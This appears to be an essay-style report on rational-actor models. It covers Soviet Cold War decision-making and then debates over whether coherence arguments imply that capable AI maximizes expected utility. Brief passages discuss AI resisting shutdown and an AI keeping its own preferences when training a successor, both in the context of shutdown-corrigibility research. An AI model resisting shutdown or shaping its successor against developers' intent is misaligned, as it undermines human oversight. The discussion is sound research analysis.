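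At the 1969 meeting, the leaders had to choose between two new intercontinental missiles. One carried more warheads, and the other was more likely to survive an attack. The choice was related to strategy, because a missile meant for retaliation has to survive the first strike. Brezhnev asked for a compromise, and the country built both. Grechko, who preferred large numbers of missiles to well-protected ones, didn't want to approve the decision. When an official came to his country house to collect his signature, he left by the back door and stayed away for several hours. He eventually signed, then used his position to delay stronger silos and mobile missiles for years.

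At times the Soviet Union had as many as 12 types of intercontinental missile in service. A proposal to cut the number to two or three failed because Dmitrii Ustinov, the Party's senior official for the defense industry, feared unemployment. Ustinov became defense minister in 1976. According to Kataev, a factory director visited Ustinov to sell him a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what the army would do with them, the director asked how he would otherwise feed his workers, and Ustinov took the missiles.

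American analysts tried to infer Soviet plans from the forces the Soviets built. The Soviets had more missiles than silos, and some analysts thought the extra ones were for reloading during a long nuclear war. The 1983 intelligence estimate projected how many spares there would be and what they were for. Allison had criticized this kind of inference from acts to goals. If the interviewees were right, factory output, rather than a plan for reloading, explained many of the missiles.

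The same testimony suggests that American restraint would not have slowed the Soviet buildup much. American weapons influenced what kinds of weapons the Soviets developed, including missiles with several warheads, but domestic pressures had more effect on how many they made. Hines therefore concluded that American mistakes about Soviet intentions had done little to drive the arms race.

### How far can we trust the interviews?

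The interviews may be unreliable because people forget things and retired officials like to defend their old organizations. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that many Soviet interviewees were uncomfortable with tape recorders, so some records come from notes or from the interviewer's memory shortly afterward. They had few documents to check the testimony against because Soviet records from after 1963 were almost entirely closed. But Hines had some lectures from the Soviet General Staff Academy and issues of a formerly confidential military journal, and he found them largely consistent with the testimony.

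The interviewees sometimes contradicted one another about facts they should have known. Several described a system called Dead Hand, which leaders could switch on in a crisis so that missiles would launch automatically after a nuclear attack. Kataev and General Varfolomei Korobushin said the Soviet Union had deployed it. Viktor Surikov, who claimed to have helped design it, said the military had rejected the automatic trigger on Korobushin's own advice. Danilevich also said the Soviets had stopped developing it because it was too dangerous.

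Sources disagree even about whether Soviet doctrine included preemption. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) says that it was never part of official doctrine, but Danilevich told Hines that doctrine had prescribed it throughout the 1960s. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as official doctrine, since the Soviets could prepare for preemption without formally endorsing it.

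Hines also had a stake in the outcome. In the 1980s he had argued that the Soviets wanted to keep a European war non-nuclear, and he believed that his superiors had stopped him from explaining this properly to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He judged that the interviews largely proved him right. He treated his surprise at some of the answers as a kind of validation, though false answers could have surprised him too.

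According to Burr and Savranskaya, Marshall wrote in a September 1995 memo that Hines had left the contractor before finishing the report, and he evidently wasn't persuaded that industry had determined the size of Soviet forces. His doubt should lower our confidence in that finding. He had promoted bureaucratic explanations of Soviet behavior for more than thirty years, so he was unlikely to reject one out of loyalty to the rational-actor model.

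Still, similar accounts came from people who had less reason than the generals to blame industry. Kataev, who worked in the Central Committee's own defense-industry department, said that when he reported waste there, his superiors told him not to concern himself with it. One of Ustinov's longtime aides also described how much power the industrial officials had. It seems safe to conclude that industry had a lot of influence over how many weapons the Soviets built, even if it didn't have the final word.

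### Which assumptions caused the errors?

Some American errors came from assuming that the Soviet government was a unified actor. One was the idea that surplus missiles must serve a war plan. The same assumption led some analysts, when Soviet officials appeared to disagree about nuclear strategy, to accept the statements that fit their own view and dismiss the rest as propaganda. Their suspicion had some basis, since Soviet propaganda did sometimes stage debates. But Grechko and his opponents really did disagree, and each side left evidence in speeches, budgets and construction.

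Other errors came from assuming that Soviet leaders were aggressive, reckless or indifferent to enormous losses. A rational-actor model doesn't require these assumptions, since survival can be one of the actor's goals. The model's simplest prediction was that the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter a Soviet attack, and no such attack occurred.

A fearful government may still prepare to strike first. Suppose Soviet leaders assign made-up utilities of 0 to peace, −100 to suffering an American first strike, and −80 to striking first and suffering whatever retaliation follows. If p is the probability that the Americans are about to attack, waiting has an expected utility of −100p and striking has −80, so the leaders strike only if p is above 80%. They hate war and would normally wait, but they want a plan for preemption in case p rises that high.

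Now suppose that faster missiles and better radar let Soviet leaders fire back before the American warheads land, which improves the outcome of being attacked from −100 to −85. Waiting then has an expected utility of −85p, and the leaders strike first only if p is above about 94%, so faster missiles make preemption less attractive. Many Americans in the 1970s instead took falling launch times as a sign that the Soviets were preparing to preempt, but the interviewees said the main purpose of faster launches had been to make retaliation possible.

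Each side also made purely technical mistakes by assuming that the other was working from the same facts. Soviet scientists thought a blast pressure of 7 pounds per square inch would kill a person, while the American figure was 40 on average. Soviet planners therefore expected nuclear weapons to do much more damage to their own advancing army than Americans realized.

The Soviets made a similar mistake about American missiles. Their tests suggested that a nuclear explosion at ground level could disable a missile in its silo up to a kilometer away. Satellite photographs showed them that American silos were close together and had relatively thin covers, so they concluded that the missiles must be for a first strike, because they could never survive one. The Americans judged silos differently because they planned to use explosions in the air, partly because they counted a silo as destroyed only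 if the damage was visible. The Soviet reasoning was logical, but it started from test results that the Americans didn't share.

The Soviets had reason to worry about American plans, though. Burr and Savranskaya point out that the American nuclear war plan consistently included an option to strike first on clear warning of an attack.

Both sides of the American debate accused each other of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing this error in official estimates, which it considers badly out of touch with Soviet military programs. Team B was right that the Soviets sought superiority and saw no conflict between deterring a war and preparing to fight one. Hines argues that Team B and its allies also mirror-imaged. They wanted the United States to prepare more seriously for nuclear war, and they described a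 Soviet Union that was already doing so. A senior strategist admitted to Hines that frustration with American policy had made him more enthusiastic about this view of the Soviets.

This last error has little to do with rational choice. Analysts arguing about what their own country should do could have made it with any model of the Soviet Union. Some also carelessly quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as evidence of Soviet policy in the 1980s.

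Better evidence would have prevented only some of these mistakes. Hines thinks outsiders could not reasonably have discovered how powerful the defense industry was, but had enough evidence to be much less certain about Soviet intentions. The senior officials he interviewed often had better judgment than the analysts who advised them, apparently because they looked at the data themselves and ignored some of the advice.

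### The 1989 debate over deterrence theory

In January 1989, while the Soviet Union still existed, the journal *World Politics* published a debate among political scientists about whether the rational-actor model needed to describe how leaders think. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended rational deterrence theory, which applies the model to threats and predicts that a state will not attack if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

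Critics had objected that real leaders don't make such calculations. Achen and Snidal answered that the theory requires leaders only to act as if they did. They compared leaders to the tennis champion Steffi Graf, who hit the ball as if she had solved physics equations. Proof that a leader was confused, emotional or bad at arithmetic would not refute the theory unless those traits led to choices that the theory ruled out.

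Achen and Snidal also argued that the critics had studied a biased set of cases. Historians write about crises and wars, which usually begin after deterrence has at least partly failed, and seldom about the periods when deterrence works and nothing happens. Someone who studies only crises could conclude that deterrence rarely works even if it nearly always does. Achen and Snidal thought case studies were valuable for suggesting theories, but that testing a theory required a sample that included cases without a crisis.

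In 1985 Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Robert Jervis published a book that examined failures of deterrence, such as Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Leaders in these cases faced strong political pressure at home, and some convinced themselves that the other side would not respond. In 1989 Lebow and Stein replied to critics that deterrence theory applied only to leaders who were rational, willing to take risks for gain and free of domestic pressure, and who could tell the challenger from the defender. They thought hardly any real leaders fit this description.

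Deterrence successes are also hard to count, because an opponent that doesn't attack may never have intended to. Suppose governments make 100 deterrent threats. In 60 cases the opponent never intended to attack. In the other 40 it would have attacked without the threat, and the threat stops it in 30 of them. Someone who studies only the ten attacks finds only failures, while someone who counts every case without an attack as a success finds a success rate of 90%. The threats worked in 30 of the 40 cases where they could have made a difference, or 75%. To calculate that rate, a researcher has to know what the opponents intended, which usually requires the detailed historical work that Achen and Snidal considered a poor test.

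Jervis objected that the theory leaves too much unexplained. It takes a leader's goals and beliefs as given, but whether deterrence works often depends on how leaders came to hold those beliefs and whether they understood the threat. He had also argued that leaders don't need to be very rational to be deterred. If so, the absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because frightened and confused leaders might also have avoided one.

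Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who had published an influential set of deterrence case studies in 1974, replied that they had chosen failures on purpose, to find out how deterrence fails. For example, an attacker may test a vague commitment with a small probe that it can easily call off. George and Smoke wanted conclusions that would help a policymaker recognize such a situation, and even an accurate average success rate across all cases would not do that.

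The two sides therefore accepted different evidence. Achen and Snidal wanted to judge the theory only by what states did, across a fair sample of cases. Their critics also wanted records and testimony about what leaders believed and intended, and counted it against the theory when leaders reached a decision in a way it didn't describe.

Hines's interviews are mostly evidence of the second kind, but they also bear on the "as if" defense. That defense works for Brezhnev in 1972, who trembled and kept asking whether the button was real. He didn't look like someone calculating expected utility, but he behaved as the theory predicted. The defense works less well for Soviet missile production. Officials there not only reasoned in an unexpected way but also built weapons the military had not asked for, and they probably would have kept building them whatever the Americans did. A model of a state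 trying to get the most security for its money predicts neither behavior.

A defender of rational-actor assumptions could answer that the Soviet Union acted as if it wanted to keep its missile factories busy. This explanation fits much of the evidence, but people could propose it only after learning about the factories. It also doesn't explain why the government agreed in 1969 to protect its missiles and then let its defense minister delay the work for years.

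The interviews also make the Soviet record weaker evidence for deterrence than it first appears. Danilevich said that the political leaders never discussed a first strike on the United States, even though military plans and exercises sometimes included one. Some of the years without a Soviet attack may therefore belong with the 60 cases in which the opponent never intended to attack. But the leaders did fear American weapons, which may be one reason they never discussed a first strike.

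## Do coherence arguments show that capable AI will maximize expected utility?

To find out whether the Soviet government had behaved as a single rational actor, Hines could interview people who had worked in it. Nobody can do this for AI systems that don't exist yet, so anyone who expects them to maximize expected utility needs a different kind of reason. The usual one is the coherence argument. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), set it out in order to reject it:

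1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies, giving up something it cares about for nothing.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximizing expected utility.

The first premise looks like a mathematical fact, and the second is a prediction about what developers will build. Critics doubt both, and some think we would learn very little from the conclusion even if it were true.

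### Circular preferences

The argument works best against an agent whose preferences are circular. In an example from AI Impacts, an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it starts with an apple and $10, and will pay 10 cents for any swap it likes. It pays to swap the apple for a quince, then the quince for a pear, then the pear for an apple. It now has an apple and $9.70, and after 33 such rounds it has an apple and 10 cents.

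An agent that foresaw this might refuse the first trade. But *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that works on agents that plan ahead. In a version with the same fruit, the agent has an apple and knows in advance that it will get up to three offers. It can pay one cent to keep the apple and end the game. If it refuses, it can swap the apple for a pear and end the game. If it refuses that too, it chooses between a quince and the apple.

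The agent reasons backward from the last offer, where it would take the quince. The second offer is therefore a choice between a pear and a quince, and the agent would take the pear. That makes the first offer a choice between a pear and an apple that costs one cent, and the agent prefers the apple. So it pays a cent for an apple it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

An agent can lose money this way even if its preferences aren't fully circular. A commenter on Thornley's post imagined an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, it pays a dollar to get B and another dollar to get A. Then someone offers it a dollar to go back to C, and it accepts because it prefers C plus a dollar to A. It ends up with C again, a dollar poorer. An agent that can compare all its options therefore has a good reason to keep its preferences transitive.

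### What do the cited theorems establish?

Alignment writers have often said that "coherence theorems" prove the first premise. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none states it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it doesn't give the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | We can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
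| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Bolker-Jeffrey | Another result of the same type | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can sell an agent bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability or it updates them in a non-standard way | They put no conditions on preferences |
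| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | It concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that capable AI will maximize expected utility. It implies that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must either maximize expected utility or follow a dominated policy. But the theorem assumes such preferences, so it can't establish that advanced AI will have them, which the coherence argument was supposed to show.

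Thornley traced the mistake to Omohundro, who claimed in 2007 to derive expected-utility maximization from the absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro's example of a traveler who keeps driving between three cities shows what is wrong with cyclic preferences. But an agent can avoid cycles without having transitive preferences if it can't compare some options. It might prefer A to B and B to C, but be unable to compare A and C. Thornley says Omohundro overlooked this possibility and also left out continuity.

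Some readers thought the dispute was about words. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that these theorems are obviously about coherence, and that one could just as well write a post called "there are no voting impossibility theorems." He also doubted that many of the people Thornley quoted believed anything as strong as the conclusion that we will be able to represent any sufficiently advanced AI as maximizing expected utility. Thornley answered that his target was the weaker claim in the first premise, and that no theorem states or implies that claim, whatever we call a coherence theorem. He is right about this, though the title may be needlessly provocative.

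### Why doesn't completeness come for free?

An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to choose something. If it reliably picks X over Y, we can infer that it prefers X. But if it sometimes picks X and sometimes Y, it isn't necessarily indifferent, because it may not rank the two at all.

Thornley replies that an agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone choosing between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot will settle the choice. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't settle the choice. This second case is a preferential gap, and it violates completeness. The person may still pick one, but that doesn't show that the two are equally good.

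This test, which involves slightly improving an option to see whether a preference appears, has several variants. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly when they reveal incomplete preferences, and concludes that they need not reveal any problem for rational choice. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) states that rationality does not require complete preferences.

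There is also a money pump against preferential gaps, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent starts with the egg. Someone offers to swap it for the album, and then offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so it might accept both trades. It would then have the egg minus a dollar when it could have kept the egg and lost nothing.

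This money pump is much weaker than the one with the fruit. The circular preferences gave the agent a reason to make every losing trade, but here it can refuse either trade without acting against any of its preferences. If it tossed a fair coin to decide each trade, it would end up with A− a quarter of the time.

The agent can also avoid the loss entirely by remembering what it has refused. Under Thornley's policy, it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has swapped A for B, it will refuse to swap B for A−, which is worse than A, but it may still swap B for something else it can't compare with A.

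Thornley gives a short proof that this policy never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can reason backward. Suppose the agent has refused A and must now choose between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that saw this coming would not have refused A.

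The policy needed one correction. Suppose an agent turns down $40 in favor of a coin toss for $100, and loses. If someone then offers it $39, the policy, read literally, forbids taking the money because $39 is worse than the $40 the agent refused, even though the alternative is nothing. After a commenter raised this kind of case, Thornley restricted the policy to situations where the agent hasn't learned the result of a gamble since turning down the earlier option.

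### Can a pump force completeness?

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley in the comments that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed the money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. But such an agent may still object, because it can foresee that the series of trades will leave it worse off.

Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer and also doesn't follow a dominated strategy. He pointed out that a rock can't lose anything it wants only because it wants nothing, and that an agent can follow a dominated strategy by passing up free money as well as by giving money away. His request for an example is fair, but the gaps in an agent's preferences can be small. Another reader answered that an agent that can't compare an apple with a banana might still trade its apple for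 a banana and $10,000.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes a more careful argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which aims to show that the four axioms are requirements of rationality. He finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. For completeness, he assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen. On that assumption, an agent that has already given up A does nothing irrational when it swaps B for A−, since it has no preference between them. Yet the two trades together are irrational, and Gustafsson holds that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. He concludes that the mistake was giving up A.

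This gives him a rule that an agent should keep A when the alternative is a later choice between A− and B. He uses this rule to build a money pump in which the agent's preferences force it to lose.

Thornley's policy violates Gustafsson's assumption, because the agent takes into account what it refused earlier. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a similar objection. The assumption has some merit, since people often make bad decisions by dwelling on costs they can't recover. But Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, while the coherence argument is meant to predict how machines will behave. If remembering past choices protects a machine from loss, we can't assume that a capable machine will ignore them.

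Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, according to Thornley. If the pump for completeness fails, those pumps don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

Thornley says that if an agent loses out because it didn't know what was coming, the problem is with its knowledge, and its preferences may be fine. But real machines often won't know what is coming. In the comments, he conceded that it may be unreasonable to assume they will when predicting AI, and that advanced AI might therefore be under some pressure to have transitive preferences after all.

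Once an agent with memory has turned down B for A, it also has to act as if it prefers A to anything worse than B. One commenter suggested that such an agent behaves as if it had picked a utility function at random and then stuck to it, and Thornley thought this sounded right. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI's behavior.

### Do agents gain by completing their preferences?

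John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had earlier proposed thinking of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. The committee trades only when it gets something it prefers. This protects it from the pump that ends in A−, but Thornley noticed that it can also make the committee miss improvements. If the committee has A and is offered a trade for B, and then a trade from B to A+, a slightly better version of A, it refuses the first trade and never gets A+.

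In the 2023 post *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the committee's members would do better by making deals with one another, and that these deals would fill in the missing preferences.

Suppose a delivery robot cares about speed and safety but has no way to trade one for the other. Tomorrow it will come to either a shortcut or a detour, with equal probability. The shortcut adds 3 points of speed and subtracts 1 of safety, while the detour adds 3 points of safety and subtracts 1 of speed. If the robot rejects any option that lowers either score, it will take neither route. It could instead commit today to taking whichever one it comes to, which would raise both scores by an average of 1 point.

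| Plan | Expected speed | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| Take neither | 0 | 0 |
| Take the shortcut but not the detour | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Take the detour but not the shortcut | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Take whichever comes up | 1 | 1 |

Taking whichever option comes up is better for both speed and safety than taking neither. A robot that adopts this plan will accept a little more danger to save time, which it would have refused before. It now acts as if it had an exchange rate between speed and safety.

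Sami Petersen answered Wentworth and Lorell in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen adapts a rule from Bradley for choosing among options that an agent can't fully compare. Under the adapted rule, the agent compares whole plans. From those that are acceptable now, it picks any that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent with preferential gaps never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, if it follows this rule and reasons backward.

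The rule stops the robot from choosing to take neither but lets it choose any of the other three plans. The robot avoids the loss that worried Wentworth and Lorell, but it still can't rank those three plans.

But whichever of these plans the robot picks, it will look like an expected-utility maximizer. Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on safety. The shortcut is worthwhile if 3w − (1 − w) > 0, or w > 1/4. The detour is worthwhile if 3(1 − w) − w > 0, or w < 3/4. So a robot that takes only the shortcut acts as if w were above 3/4, one that takes only the detour acts as if w were below 1/4, and one that takes whichever comes up acts as if w were in between.

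A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule seems to complete the agent's preferences at the start. Petersen thinks this confuses what an agent picks with what it prefers. His example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to go the other way.

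Petersen's distinction may not matter much for predicting what the robot will do tomorrow. It matters more when an agent meets options it had never considered, because its plan doesn't already settle them. Petersen proves that even then, however many choices the agent faces, there will always be some sets of options it never learns to rank.

The distinction could also matter to developers, because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI that lets people shut it down. A maximizer that is indifferent between continuing and being shut down will stop being indifferent if either becomes slightly better. An AI with a preferential gap between the two would still prefer neither after such a small change, so it might not make even a small sacrifice to keep itself running. Researchers who believed the coherence argument would have had little reason to try this, since they would have expected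 a capable AI to close the gap.

### Does every behavior maximize some utility function?

Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion of the coherence argument doesn't rule out any behavior, because every behavior maximizes some utility function. Even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximizes the function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what it does in each situation and 0 to doing anything else.

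The same trick explains away money pumps. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and another to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent's preferences look circular, but perhaps it wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case each trade gave it what it wanted.

The first premise therefore needs an assumption about what the agent cares about. Thornley made this point in the comments, using the example of an agent that keeps paying to change its ice cream. The agent is wasting its money if it cares about flavors, but it may be doing exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. We therefore can't apply the argument to an actual AI without already knowing something about its goals.

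Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behavior could be coherent but denies that this makes the argument useless. Coherence can make a behavior less likely without making it impossible. And an agent's actual preferences may conflict even though an observer can always invent a utility function that fits its behavior.

In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a discount of $1 a week for going only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. If the assistant actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could explain its choices by supposing that it wanted exactly this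 sequence.

Grace also compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off eventually, when the couple resolve their conflict.

Grace sees three ways an AI could be pushed toward coherence. The AI might correct itself, its makers might correct it or select more coherent versions, or coherent agents might beat incoherent ones in competition. Grace guesses that the resulting agent would usually resemble the original with less internal conflict. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of balls. It would also waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively, just as a company gets more done by sticking with any one of three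 chief executives than by cycling through all three and their different plans.

This is a good answer to Shah if the agent already has something like ordinary preferences, but it doesn't show that the pressure is strong. Grace notes that after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of decisions about gambles.

An AI Impacts page, written mainly by Grace, lists conditions an agent would probably have to meet before it changed itself. It would have to notice the inconsistency, face a realistic chance of a loss large enough to matter, see the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. Omohundro's self-improving machine meets all these conditions because he designed the example that way, but an actual AI might meet only some of them.

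### Is exploitation worth avoiding?

The case for the second premise, that advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies, is that developers put a lot of work into making AI competent, and losing money for nothing is incompetent. Bales grants that this work should make AI less exploitable, but doubts that it will remove the problem altogether.

Even organizations that face a lot of competition remain exploitable. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent even though the board's are circular. A democracy's preferences can be circular in a similar way as governments change. Companies keep voting, presumably because nobody exploits this circularity or because voting has other advantages.

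Incoherent preferences that leave an AI open to exploitation do no harm if nobody exploits them. To take money from an AI with circular preferences about a rare mineral through repeated trades, someone would have to know about the preferences, want to exploit them and have some of the mineral. Coherence also wouldn't protect an AI from fraudsters who deceive it or skilled investors who know more than it does, even if it maximized expected utility perfectly. A developer might do better to teach the AI to understand the stock market than to make it coherent.

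An AI might not want to fix its own inconsistencies, either. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it is helping to train its successor. To be consistent, the successor has to lose one of these preferences. If it ends up preferring A to C, it might spend money to get A instead of C. The first AI prefers C to A, so it would regard this as paying for something worse. It might therefore hesitate to remove the inconsistency, although Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to remove such flaws.

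Bales also finds a gap in the first premise that is unrelated to completeness. No known money pump forces an agent to satisfy continuity. Suppose an agent won't accept any risk of disaster, however small, in exchange for a better prize. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of disaster, or even a 0.001% chance. That isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look strange, because the penny buys a reduction in risk that the agent values.

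Bales rejects the argument in its original form but offers a weaker one: pressure to avoid exploitation will probably bring AI closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations that come up often. Bales thinks evidence about what AI systems will want may turn out to be more informative than this argument, and recommends using several kinds of model together.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, goes further and argues that rational agents don't have to comply with expected-utility theory at all, partly because people may have values that can't be measured on a single scale. The paper adds that the theory leaves open which preferences are acceptable, and it favors aligning AI with standards suited to its social role rather than with anyone's preferences.

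Their argument is mostly about what AI should be like, so it doesn't refute the prediction that capable AI will maximize expected utility. Even if rationality allows preferential gaps, training might remove them. But if incomplete preferences are reasonable, developers can choose whether to preserve them, so the prediction depends partly on what developers decide.

### How does this differ from the Cold War case?

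The rational-actor model that Allison criticized assumed a government's consistency without explaining it. The coherence argument at least proposes that an AI's consistency would come from training, selection and self-correction. The analysts who inferred Soviet aims from Soviet missiles had not claimed that anything similar had shaped the Soviet government.

They would have had trouble making that case. Inconsistency was expensive for the Soviet Union, and some officials noticed the waste, but Ustinov wanted to keep the missile factories busy. In AI Impacts' terms, people in the government could detect the problem, but those with the power to fix it didn't see it as a loss. No outsider could retrain the government, and states rarely compete so fiercely that the less consistent ones disappear.

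A developer has much more control over an AI and can test it on a huge number of tasks, change the whole model in response, and discard versions that do badly. If inconsistency makes a model fail at those tasks, training should reduce it. So the evidence that governments stayed inconsistent isn't enough on its own to show that AI will.

The comparison is still a reason to check what training rewards. Training rewards success at particular tasks, and few of those are likely to involve a series of trades designed to exploit the model. We might expect a model trained to manage investments to be consistent about money, but that gives us little reason to expect it to rank every possible future. Developers may also reward an AI for conflicting goals, like the robot's speed and safety, without ever deciding how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

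Coherence arguments give a capable agent a good reason to avoid circular preferences about things it wants and is likely to trade. They give it a much weaker reason to have complete preferences, since an agent that doesn't rank every pair of options can avoid sure losses by planning or by remembering what it refused. They don't show whether an AI will want resources or resist shutdown, because that depends on its goals.

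Some of Thornley's critics suggested more modestly that expected-utility maximizers are a simple and natural type of agent, and that people trying to build the most powerful AI they can will probably end up with something close to one. Thornley said this could well be right. He mainly wanted to reject the idea that a powerful agent that doesn't start out as a maximizer will become one because it would otherwise lose out. The critics' modest view may be true, but it is a guess about what training produces, and no theorem about preferences can confirm it.

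## Do limits on computation and knowledge still matter for very capable agents?

An agent can have coherent preferences and still not know which option best satisfies them. To find out, it needs computing power and facts about the world. People are short of both, and so were Cold War governments, which is partly why those governments relied on routines. If a very capable AI had plenty of both, the model of an ideal maximizer might describe it well, even though it describes people badly.

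### Good enough instead of best

The best-known alternative to the maximizer comes from Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon wanted to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory with a chooser whose knowledge and computing ability were realistic. He saw no evidence that people do, or even can do, the calculations that maximizing expected utility requires when a choice is at all complex.

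Simon (1953) wrote the first version of the 1955 paper, under the same title, as a consultant to RAND, and the Office of Naval Research supported some of the later work. Competition Policy International, which reprinted the 1955 paper, traces the name "bounded rationality" to a book Simon published in 1957.

Simon replaced the search for the best option with an aspiration level, the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Searching only until an option is good enough is called satisficing. A rational seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but may have to accept or refuse the first offer before the second one arrives.

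The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. People may also look for new options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice led to a large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't calculate. They were very reluctant to choose from the options he gave them and tried to invent something safer, much as Wohlstetter did when he disliked both of Hitch's bomber forces.

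A satisficer doesn't need complete preferences, either. Someone comparing jobs can set a minimum for salary and another for climate without deciding how much money good weather is worth.

This method can greatly reduce computation. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could go in about 10^24 different ways, but he had to examine fewer than 100.

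Many economists were unmoved. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that distinguished economists, including Milton Friedman, were content to let others study how people decide, as long as that work wasn't considered economics. Their indifference would be reasonable if satisficing and maximizing led to nearly the same choices, and sometimes they do.

### When cheaper thinking is enough

Suppose an agent looks at options one at a time. Each is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and each look costs c. If the best option so far is worth t, the next one beats it with probability 1 − t, and by (1 − t)/2 on average when it does. Another look is therefore worth (1 − t)²/2. The agent should stop once this is no more than c, which happens when it has found an option worth at least

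t = 1 − √(2c).

If each look subtracts 0.02 from the agent's result, the agent should accept anything worth 0.8 or more, which takes five looks on average. If each look subtracts 0.0002, it should hold out for at least 0.98, which takes fifty on average. After these deductions, its average result is 0.80 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. An agent that could see every option with no deduction would get almost exactly 1, so making the deduction a hundred times smaller removes nine tenths of the shortfall.

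The agent gets the full benefit only if it raises its standards, as this table of average results after costs shows.

| Lowest value the agent accepts | Result when a look costs 0.02 | Result when a look costs 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Raising the aspiration level when good options are easy to find, as Simon suggested, would move the agent in the right direction. But to calculate the ideal level, the agent has to know how much time and effort searching takes and how the options' values are distributed. In an appendix, Simon worked out the lowest price a house seller should ideally accept each day. It equals the average price the seller would eventually get by refusing today's offers and choosing well from then on. Calculating it takes almost complete information about future offers. Simon expected a real seller to start high,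 see what came in, and adjust. A faster computer wouldn't remove this difficulty, because the missing information is about buyers who haven't appeared yet.

### When the options multiply

The search example also assumes that good options are common. In it, one option in fifty is worth at least 0.98, however many options there are. In many planning problems, though, each extra step multiplies the number of possible plans, but only a few of them work.

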